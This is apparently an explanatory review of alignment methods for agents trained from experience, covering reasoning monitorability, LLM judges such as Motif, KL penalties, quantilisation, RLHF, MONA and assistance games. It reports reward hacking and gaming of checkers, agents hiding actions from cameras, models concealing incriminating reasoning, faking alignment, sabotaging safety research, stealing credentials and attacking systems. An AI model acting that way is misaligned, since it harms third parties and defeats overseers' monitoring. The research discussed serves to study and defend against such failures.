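Models are becoming able to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimates the length of competition maths problem that a model can solve half the time without written reasoning. The estimate is 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute notes that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. It also found that Astra's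 written reasoning was more compressed than before and had more phrases of unclear meaning, but was still generally understandable.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol but is also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. The overview reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Davies and Bearman write that Google DeepMind also describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its strongest models.

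It is not clear how much of the decline comes from reinforcement learning. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports OpenAI's explanation that smarter models need less written reasoning, and that neither direct pressure on the reasoning text nor a change of architecture is responsible. The commentary agrees that capability is a large part of the cause but argues that the drop is too steep for capability to explain all of it. It points to Astra's use of recurrent depth, a design that lets a network do more computation before it writes each word, though OpenAI considers the effect of that design small.

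Silver and Sutton seem to expect reasoning to move away from text. They call it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for computation, and think a self-learning system could find more efficient ones, including symbolic or continuous forms. They also argue that an agent trained to imitate human thought inherits its mistakes. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and only experiments would have corrected it. Their example of a different approach is AlphaProof, which proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

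The argument about inherited mistakes supports testing beliefs against the world, which an agent can do while writing in English. The efficiency argument is a greater threat to monitoring. Davies and Bearman describe research models that reason in internal states without text, and note that competition may push developers towards them, though no developer has confirmed using such a design in a frontier model. Yu's finding that readability did not reduce accuracy comes from small models on puzzles, so it is weak evidence about what an agent that could invent its own medium would lose by reasoning readably.

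### Giving the language to the supervisor

Since the judge in constitutional training can be a separate model, developers could put the human prior in the agent's supervisor and leave the agent as it is. The supervisor gives the agent's behavior a numerical score based on the principles. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) is an early system of this kind for NetHack, a game in which a player explores a randomly generated dungeon.

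NetHack displays a short message on 10–20% of screens, such as "The door opens." The researchers collected screens from a program that was learning to maximise the game score. They then gave pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model whose pretraining data included text about NetHack, and asked which message in each pair was the better sign of progress. Llama 2 could also choose neither.

Next, a small network learned a reward r for each message so that the probability of preferring message a to message b was

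P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

If opening a door has a reward of 2 and bumping into a wall has a reward of 0, the network predicts that Llama 2 will choose the door 88% of the time. The researchers set rewards below a threshold to zero and reduced the rest each time a message recurred, so that the agent could not keep earning reward by repeatedly opening and closing one door.

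Finally, they trained an agent on this reward by reinforcement learning, sometimes adding the game's own reward. The agent had no pretraining on text and never consulted Llama 2 while playing. Its observations included the messages, but it had to learn from scratch how to use them.

The agent trained only on the judge's reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. It also survived longer and was less likely to kill its pet. Changing a sentence in Llama 2's instructions changed how the agent played. An agent whose judge was told to prefer gold collected 106% more of it than an agent whose judge had no such instruction, and one whose judge was told to prefer combat killed 150% more monsters. An agent whose judge was told to prefer going deeper made only 17% more descents. The messages this last judge rewarded most included "You can see again", which has no obvious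 connection with stairs.

The most worrying result came from a task that rewarded the agent for finding a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. With the judge's reward and the task reward combined, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold, eat the corpse and hallucinate, then stand peacefully near a monster until the monster looked like the oracle, which the program checking for success counted as finding the real one.

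Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, because they lacked the skills to survive long enough. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, since two rewards that were harmless separately led to specification gaming when combined. A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning led the agent to go down and look for the real oracle. A developer could hardly have predicted either outcome by reading the prompts.

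Later systems extend the idea. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) has a language model label NetHack messages as helpful or unhelpful during the agent's training, so the reward can cover situations that no earlier player reached. Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, could remove the need for messages, which matters in settings such as a warehouse, where most events have no written description. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains agents on ratings from these models. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) treats the vision-language model as an imperfect teacher and uses its guidance selectively while the agent learns a policy it can run alone.

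### Whether the supervisor can keep up

Byrnes doubts that supervision by other AI systems would help with agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. He considers current language models basically trustworthy but not competent enough to make much difference. This objection gets weaker as language models improve, but his other objections would apply to a competent supervisor too.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a language model that already behaves reasonably, and a penalty usually keeps it close to where it started. Without such limits, the model finds text that the reward model wrongly scores highly, often gibberish. An agent trained from scratch needs much stronger optimisation to learn anything at all, and Byrnes expects a capable one to competently pursue whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

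Motif is a partial counterexample, since its agent trained from random weights on a learned judge's reward and played sensibly. But the game generated the messages that the judge scored, and the agent had few ways to fake one. In the oracle task, the agent did find a way to change the checker's input. A robot rewarded by a vision-language model could likewise learn to do what looks safe on camera, whether or not it is safe.

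Byrnes also argues that an agent which keeps learning will eventually know more than its supervisor can follow. Suppose that after six months in one building the robot starts parking across aisle seven every Tuesday. It may have learned that a delivery blocks the main route that day, or it may be keeping workers away from the stop button. A supervisor that spot-checks one Tuesday cannot tell which without knowing most of what the robot has learned. If the supervisor learns all of that, its own concepts and motives may shift. Motif's judge avoided this risk because its reward stayed fixed during training, but a fixed judge falls further behind as the agent learns.

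A supervisor whose judgement comes from human writing may be unable to evaluate some behaviour. A judge trained on Go commentary, for example, would probably have given AlphaGo's Move 37 a low score. Motif's judge has a similar bias, because it rewards events that people expect to lead to progress, such as a door opening. Developers could instead use a grounded reward to measure how well the agent does, and have the judge check only for harm. A judge can recognise that a robot has knocked over a worker without understanding the robot's route.

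This would work for harms that are visible when they happen, or soon enough afterwards to correct the agent, but not for a plan whose individual steps all look harmless. Debate is meant for cases like that, but the robot cannot argue about its own plans. Language models would have to learn what the robot knows before they could argue on its behalf.

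## Keeping an agent close to human behaviour

A language model can be penalised for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the same model before reinforcement learning began. The penalty limits how far the model can exploit a judge's mistakes. Because the earlier model imitates people, staying close to it rules out most of the strange behaviour that a flawed reward would otherwise encourage. This requires neither a list of forbidden actions nor an understanding of what the agent is doing. But all of the safety comes from the reference policy, and an agent trained mainly on its own experience may have no human-like policy to stay close to.

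### The penalty

With a penalty for straying, training maximises

average reward of π − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / π_ref(a)]

summed over the possible actions a. It is zero when the policies are identical, and large when the new policy often does something that the reference almost never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain it as the evidence an observer would gain, on average, that the new policy and not the reference had produced the actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

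For a single choice, the best policy under this objective multiplies each action's reference probability by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the warehouse robot can slow down at a blind corner or take it at full speed, that speeding earns 2 points more, and that λ is 0.5. Its odds of speeding are then e⁴, or about 55, times the reference's odds. If the reference imitates careful drivers who speed there one time in a million, the trained robot speeds about one time in 18,000. If it imitates drivers who speed 1% of the time, the robot speeds 36% of the time. If the reference is the robot's own random early policy, which speeds half the time, the robot speeds 98% of the time. A stronger penalty would hardly help in the last case, because even a perfect copy of the random policy would speed half the time.

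### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a related method, the quantiliser, which limits how hard an agent optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks the plans that the reference policy might produce by expected score and keeps the best fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely the reference policy was to choose it, instead of always picking the highest-scoring plan. With q = 0.01 and 10,000 equally likely plans, it picks one of the top 100.

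This makes any given plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. In the worst case, every harmful plan is among the top scorers, so

expected harm ≤ expected harm of the reference policy / q

The bound holds however wrong the score is, as long as harm is measured as zero or more, with no credit for preventing it. If a human-like reference causes a disaster in one of every million plans, q = 0.01 limits the agent's chance of disaster to one in ten thousand. If the reference is a random explorer that causes a disaster in one of every thousand plans, the limit is one in ten. The bound still applies without a human prior, but it no longer guarantees much safety.

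A random reference also makes the quantiliser less useful. Even the best 1% of random motor commands produce only aimless movement, while experienced drivers' best 1% of plans are good. To find a random sequence that ships a parcel, engineers might need q = 10⁻⁹, and the limit on the probability of disaster would then be far above one and so guarantee nothing.

The guarantee also weakens with repetition. A robot that quantilises separately at three decisions in a row can make a harmful sequence up to a million (100³) times as likely as before. To avoid this, engineers would have to apply the method to whole plans, which is difficult for an agent that acts for months.

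### Measuring actions or situations

The KL penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the penalty for other agents should compare the situations they reach. In one of their tests, an agent gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes actions close to those of the reference policy, but the small differences add up and leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy, which is how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

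Another method replaces the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which more heavily penalises situations that are much rarer under the reference policy than under the new one. A situation that is 1,000 times as common under the new policy adds ln(1,000), or about 6.9, to the average that makes up the KL divergence, and 999 to the average that makes up χ².

Their argument starts from a definition of a reasonable proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for what designers really want. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward across the situations that the reference policy visits. If the correlation is r, then

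true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

with both gains measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8 and training improves the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the agent may have become worse.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on faulty rewards in four non-language settings and scored them on the true reward. Higher scores are better, and the score shown for each penalty is for the strength that worked best.

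| | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the traffic simulator, the agent trained without a penalty blocked motorway on-ramps, which raised the average speed but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so a penalty for unusual situations prevented it. Finding the best penalty strength required access to the true reward, which developers would not normally have, although the χ² penalty on occupancy also worked over a wider range of strengths.

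So reference policies can protect agents that use no language. But in each setting the researchers chose a sensible reference, and for traffic they based it on a standard model of human driving. The bound also measures improvement over the reference policy. If the warehouse robot's reference drives into shelves, the bound can guarantee that the robot does better than the reference, but it may still hit shelves often.

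### An imitator is not the person

Engineers could give the robot a human-like reference by recording people who drive it by remote control and training a network to imitate them. Cohen and colleagues show that a robot can be close to such an imitator without being close to the people. Suppose the drivers would never push past a worker, but the imitator was trained on too few recordings to rule this out and gives it a probability of one in ten thousand. A robot that always pushes past is then 9.2 nats from the imitator and infinitely far from the drivers. Quantilisation has the same weakness, since its bound depends on how often the imitator causes harm.

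The problem is worst in situations that have never come up. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators and favours simple ones. One such hypothesis is that the drivers behave normally until the first power cut and from then on do whatever maximises the robot's reward. No recording made before a power cut contradicts this, so the imitator has to give it some weight. The robot can therefore switch to maximising reward after the power cut while adding only a small, one-off amount to the KL divergence. Adding recordings reduces the problem extremely slowly, because there is always some simple event that has not happened yet.

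In one experiment, the language model Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on the same model played a teacher. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded, and it had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing so that the student would also say nothing, because an empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. Starting this pattern used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none. Longer conversations therefore contained at least as large a share of silence, although the divergence per word was lower.

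A budget of 10 nats also produced many empty replies. When the language model GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model's over the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. The experiment confirms that an agent with a small budget can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It does not confirm the theory's prediction that, for much more capable agents, this simple behaviour will be whatever maximises reward.

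Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda propose a more cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If three plausible models of the drivers put the chance of pushing past a worker at 0%, 0.1% and 2%, the imitator uses 0%, and the robot could not do it under any finite KL budget. They prove that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator.

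This design needs people to give demonstrations and answer requests for help, but it does not need a model trained on human text, so in principle it suits the robot. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of it. Staying close to human behaviour also limits what an agent can achieve. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's model of human play gave Move 37 a probability of about one in ten thousand. Playing it therefore adds 9.2 nats to the divergence, the same amount as pushing past the worker, so the divergence cannot be used to distinguish a brilliant move from a dangerous one.

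### How language models come to behave like people

Language models have a human-like reference policy because pretraining, unusually, turns the human behaviour a model observes into the model's own behaviour, without any reward for imitation. Byrnes points out in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that when a model observes that the next letter in a text is "a", training makes it more likely to write "a" in the same context.

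An agent with a body, by contrast, observes images and sounds and acts by sending commands to motors. The warehouse robot may learn to predict that a worker will hold a door open for a colleague, but that prediction does not change the commands it sends to its gripper. If open doors help it ship parcels, it may use the prediction to get through more quickly.

Byrnes compares this with seeing a man queue for ice cream. An observer learns that people who queue get ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some. People do often copy each other, but Byrnes argues that they do so because they want to. For example, someone might take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, but avoid it if a person they despise does. He concludes that a language model's apparent kindness is some evidence that it will behave well in future, because the model inherits its tendencies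 from people, but that the same apparent kindness in an experience-trained agent is not.

Remote-control recordings partly avoid this problem, because they consist of commands that the robot can send. But they show only how people drive a robot, which is a tiny part of the human behaviour described in a language model's training text. Video of people's everyday lives would cover more, but somebody would have to work out which motor commands match what the people did.

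In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) reach a similar conclusion about agents trained from random weights. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Programs that learned chess, shogi and Go from scratch had no personas to select from, so their goal-directed behaviour cannot have come from a persona.

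### Whether human tendencies survive reinforcement learning

Starting from human text offers much lasting protection only if what a language model inherits from people survives reinforcement learning. One reason to expect it to survive is that reinforcement learning changes models less than other kinds of training do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught small language models mathematics, science and how to use software tools, and taught a robot control model to pick up a can. They rewarded only success and added no KL penalty. The models kept their earlier skills almost intact, whereas models that learned the same tasks from worked examples forgot much more.

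Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training data. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of behaviour the model already produces, while training on worked examples can move it towards quite different behaviour. KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. The researchers also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a common form of reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one.

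Language models may therefore stay fairly close to human behaviour even if nobody adds a penalty. The same tendency would keep an agent trained from scratch close to its random starting policy instead. The tests also measured skills and knowledge more than values. The closest successful policy need not be honest, so the tendency could favour cheating if that is the easiest way to succeed.

Training that rewards cheating can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this other misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues explain both results through personas. In their account, a model that cheats without being asked to takes on other traits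 of a dishonest character, because its cheating fits such a character. Cheating on request is only a sign of obedience, so it doesn't have this effect. They compare this with how a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully on stage learns to act.

If that explanation is right, the spread of misbehaviour depends on the human prior. A robot that learns to count a parcel twice was not trained on text about dishonest people, so it should not start sabotaging other work as a result. For the same reason, teaching it to count honestly should not make it honest in other tasks.

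Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test in 2026, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large model with extensive reinforcement learning in 80 environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulated security tests, the trained model stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, even after it had described those systems as real. The original model never made an unauthorised attack. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and no way to earn reward by misbehaving, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself.

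Heavy reinforcement learning therefore seems to have overridden the model's inherited restraint where breaking rules was rewarded, and left it mostly in place elsewhere. That makes the damage hard to find, and the researchers report that ordinary alignment tests barely reveal it. Anthropic had a similar experience with released models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases where Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and reports that the company's audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe.

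*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how far models drift from people in general by testing how well they predict the choices of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Models consistently predicted people less well after post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, this drop grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, and some of the lost resemblance consists of human errors that developers want to remove.

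More of what models learn in pretraining seems to survive inside them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits. In the model OLMo-3, these patterns formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and researchers could still use them to steer the finished model. Post-training changed how strongly the traits showed but did not erase the patterns.

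*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that small models benefited from learning a desired character during pretraining, though further training could weaken the effect. It concludes that post-training can select a character but cannot install values that the model did not learn in pretraining. If this also holds for larger models, developers could not rely on a brief final stage of training to give the warehouse robot values it had not learned from experience.

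Marks and colleagues did not find that their persona account became less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. They think it might become less accurate if developers use much more reinforcement learning, or if models have to work in ways that no human character does, such as reading industrial sensors or directly running hundreds of factories. An agent trained mainly on its own experience might do that kind of work from the start.

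## Learning a reward from human comparisons and approval

Engineers can watch what the warehouse robot does and say which behaviour they prefer, even without a human-like policy to keep it close to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is now best known for training chatbots, but its early successes were with agents that, like this robot, started from random weights and used no language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games.

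### Comparing short clips

Their method runs three processes at once:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts. The reward model is a second neural network, also untrained at first.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
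3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the choices so far.

The reward model gives every step a reward and adds up the rewards in each clip. It converts the two totals into a predicted preference with the rule Motif later used for game messages, so a difference of 2 again gives a predicted 88% chance that the person will prefer the higher-scoring clip. If the person does prefer that clip, the training penalty is −ln(0.88), or about 0.13. If the person picks the other clip, the penalty is about 2.1, so surprising answers change the model most. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes even on obvious pairs.

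On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the tasks' true reward functions. On seven Atari games, results with 5,500 comparisons were mixed. The agent did as well as one trained on the true reward in some games, but in Qbert it never got past the first level. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

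The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons in under an hour. Methods that infer a goal from a person's behavior would struggle here, because nobody can easily demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body.

Human knowledge enters this method only through the choices people make. On one walking task, a robot learned better from contractors told to prefer a robot that was "standing upright" than from a program that answered according to the true reward. The robot needed no concept of standing upright because it received only a numerical reward. The method can therefore be used on an agent with neither a human prior nor a language interface.

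### Teaching safety through comparisons

A robot that starts from random weights has to do something dangerous before anyone can mark that action as bad. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* by collecting the comparisons inside a learned simulator. The simulator is a world model trained on recordings of past driving that contain no rewards. A person drives in it for a few minutes, where crashes hurt no one, then compares pairs of clips from those drives and gives a reason for each choice.

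The reason for a person's choice between two clips changes the label that the reward model learns from. With one suitable set of weights, for example, a clip the person simply prefers gets a label of 0.75, and a clip chosen because the other was unsafe gets a label of 1. A label of 0.75 trains the model to predict a 75% preference, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1. A label of 1 keeps widening the difference, so safety counts for more than ordinary progress. Different reasons, such as driving on grass or hitting another car, can have their own weights.

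The finished agent plans with the world model instead of using a trained policy. It simulates many action sequences, scores them with the reward model, carries out the start of the best one and plans again. In car-racing games with real users, the reasons could make the car significantly safer, or safer in the way a user cared about most, though sometimes performance or other kinds of safety got worse. But the approach depends on the recordings. A world model trained on nothing resembling an injured worker is unlikely to predict one correctly.

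Supervisors may also want different things. One wants the warehouse robot to be fast and another wants it to be quiet, but both reject clips in which it hits someone. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to recover the preference they share. They model each person's reward as a personal part plus a penalty of K for anything unsafe. If the personal part stays between −1 and 1 per step, its totals for two 50-step runs can differ by at most 100 points. With K above 100, everyone therefore prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons would then also rank every safe run above every unsafe one.

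The same reward model also learns the personal goals of whoever answers most often. In one test, the largest group wanted a simulated runner to move at a speed of 0 rather than 5, and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The model still scored safe runs above unsafe ones, but it overrated slow ones. Adding its score to the reward for a new task that required speed would therefore slow the runner down.

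Lin and Brown address this by learning a set of skills from the comparisons instead of a single reward. Each skill is a way of behaving that some of the crowd would prefer. For a new task, a second policy learns to choose among the skills, using only that task's reward. Since the crowd's shared rules shaped every skill, combinations of skills tend to be safe too. Agents trained this way behaved unsafely much less often than agents trained directly on the task reward, and performed about as well as agents that received the true safety penalty. However, a crowd can also share blind spots, and the method can recover only rules that people applied when they compared the clips.

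### When people's comparisons stop working

Raters often see only part of what happened. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on large torques (turning forces in the joints) from the standard reward functions for their robot tasks, because people cannot see torque in a video. They suspected that the agent failed at Qbert because short clips of the game are confusing. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so giving raters more context takes more of their time.

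Suppose a supervisor compares two clips of the warehouse robot from a wall camera. In one, the robot takes the last corner at full speed, and in the other it waits. A worker had to jump out of the way in the faster clip, but a stack of crates hid the worker from the camera. The supervisor prefers the faster clip, so the reward model learns to score speeding past crates highly. Reinforcement learning can then teach the robot to leave crates in front of the camera, and clips of it putting down a crate would show nothing obviously wrong.

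A strategy can also be fully visible but too unfamiliar to judge. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent that does something incomprehensible may have found a good strategy that people missed, or may have reached a situation where the reward is wrong. They do not think people can generally tell which. Go players could judge Move 37 by the result of the game, but the warehouse has no equally trustworthy final score.

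The reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Leo Gao and colleagues later studied this problem, called reward-model over-optimisation, more systematically. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises their finding that as training optimises a learned reward more strongly, performance measured by a trusted standard first rises and then falls.

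One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the agent changes. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons about half as often each time the length of training doubled, which suits an agent whose behaviour eventually settles. If an agent keeps learning while in use, as Sutton and Javed intend, people would have to keep comparing its behaviour for as long as it runs. Fresh comparisons would fix the Pong problem but not the camera problem, because the new clips would come from the same blocked camera.

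### Approving one step at a time

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is Google DeepMind's attempt to prevent plans like the one with the crates without anyone having to detect them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it. MONA replaces the later reward with an overseer's opinion:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the reward now plus the expected future reward.
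- MONA maximises the reward now plus the overseer's approval.

The overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what it leads to. Suppose leaving a crate in front of the camera earns the robot nothing immediately but lets it earn 3 extra points later by speeding. Ordinary training credits most of those points to leaving the crate there. Under MONA, the overseer might give 0.1 for leaving the crate there and 0.6 for fetching the next parcel, so the robot learns to fetch the parcel. This works even if the overseer suspects nothing, as long as leaving a crate in that spot does not look useful.

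Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Camera Dropbox, a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. But it can block the camera's view with a box and then score twice. The main experiment used a table of values for every situation rather than a language model or any other neural network.

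The approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended. With this approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that optimised over more steps learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed to optimise over more steps to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some number of steps gave good performance without any gaming.

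Farquhar and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the task. Heath confirmed the result from their published data, then replaced the perfect approval with approval that a simple model had learned from examples. The table includes Heath's best run with learned approval.

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
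| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

The result with perfect approval shows that the mechanism works on an agent without a human prior, but it assumes an overseer that already knows how to do the task. The run with learned approval is hard to interpret. Heath notes that its training was much shorter and that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

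Approval also has to be based on predicted outcomes rather than measured ones. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions from its summaries. In one version, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the score of that decision served as the approval. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which influenced the frozen model's decisions.

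MONA conflicts with Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards because it uses measurements only for the immediate result of a step and relies on people's expectations for everything later. Byrnes observes in his reply to Silver and Sutton that one group at DeepMind wanted agents to find effective strategies that people do not understand, while another was working out how to prevent this.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

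MONA does not stop an agent from gaming its reward in a single step. If the robot can make one dangerous turn look safe on camera, the overseer will still approve it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step tricks are easier to catch, because one step offers fewer ways to mislead an overseer, and that they can do less damage. Developers would have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

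The overseer can also be wrong about where a step leads. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, raises this objection with Lindner, one of MONA's designers, using an example from the researcher Richard Ngo. In the example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines the finished book and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda. The approval then rewards a harmful long-term plan even though the AI optimised only one step.

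Filan also asks what happens if the first step of a harmful plan looks exactly as good as an honest step. MONA would then give the agent no reason to prefer either. Lindner answers that overseers will usually rate the honest step at least slightly higher, and that if the two tie, the language model in their coding test would tend not to start with the dishonest one. An agent trained from random weights has no such tendency, so MONA's protection would depend more on the overseer noticing a difference.

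Byrnes accepts that MONA solves the problem it was designed for, in which training accidentally rewards an agent for small, unnoticed grabs for power. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he mainly objects that MONA may reduce the agent's capability so much that it cannot do anything important. He asks the reader to imagine an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world will end as soon as it is sent and that the boss will then judge the email. This employee cares only about how the next email looks, not about what it achieves.

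In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel bolts. An overseer who has not followed the whole design cannot know whether this is the right question. The overseer must also pick it out from thousands of similar questions, because the AI is not trying to advance the project. Similarly, if an AI asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety, saying it is unsure of the rules, the overseer cannot check whether it really is unsure. The overseer would also reject moves like AlphaGo's Move 37, whose value people cannot see in advance.

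Farquhar and colleagues agree about Move 37 and do not recommend MONA for current systems. In a companion post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that giving up brilliant but incomprehensible plans is probably worthwhile once agents are far more capable than people. An overseer can recognise a good plan without having thought of it, and could spend thousands of hours researching a single step or ask the agent to explain it. The researchers also prove that if approval matches the value function of an expert policy, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. In their coding experiment, the MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary agent on tests the agents wrote themselves, but higher on independent tests.

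These answers address the missing context better than they address Move 37, and some do not apply to the warehouse robot, which cannot explain its steps to an overseer. The robot also begins with motor commands, and a person cannot tell whether one small turn of a wheel will help deliver a parcel. Engineers could first train the robot to drive and grip with ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator, then use MONA for larger steps such as choosing a route. They would still need a learned approval model, because nobody can review every choice of route, and that model could fail under strong optimisation just as a learned reward does.

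## Assistance games: acting for a person whose goal is unknown

Comparisons and approval turn a person's opinion into a number for the agent to maximise, so anything the person overlooks becomes part of the agent's target. In an assistance game, the target is what the person actually wants, which the agent does not know and has to infer from the person's behaviour.

### Two players and one hidden goal

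The usual definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for the reward parameters, which describe the person's goal. The human knows θ. The robot knows only which values are possible and how likely each one was at the start. In the warehouse, θ might be how much a supervisor cares about unbroken glass compared with fast delivery.

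An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward that best explains a person's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with using it for assistance. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn to help that person get coffee, but if it adopts the inferred reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, which is often a poor way to teach.

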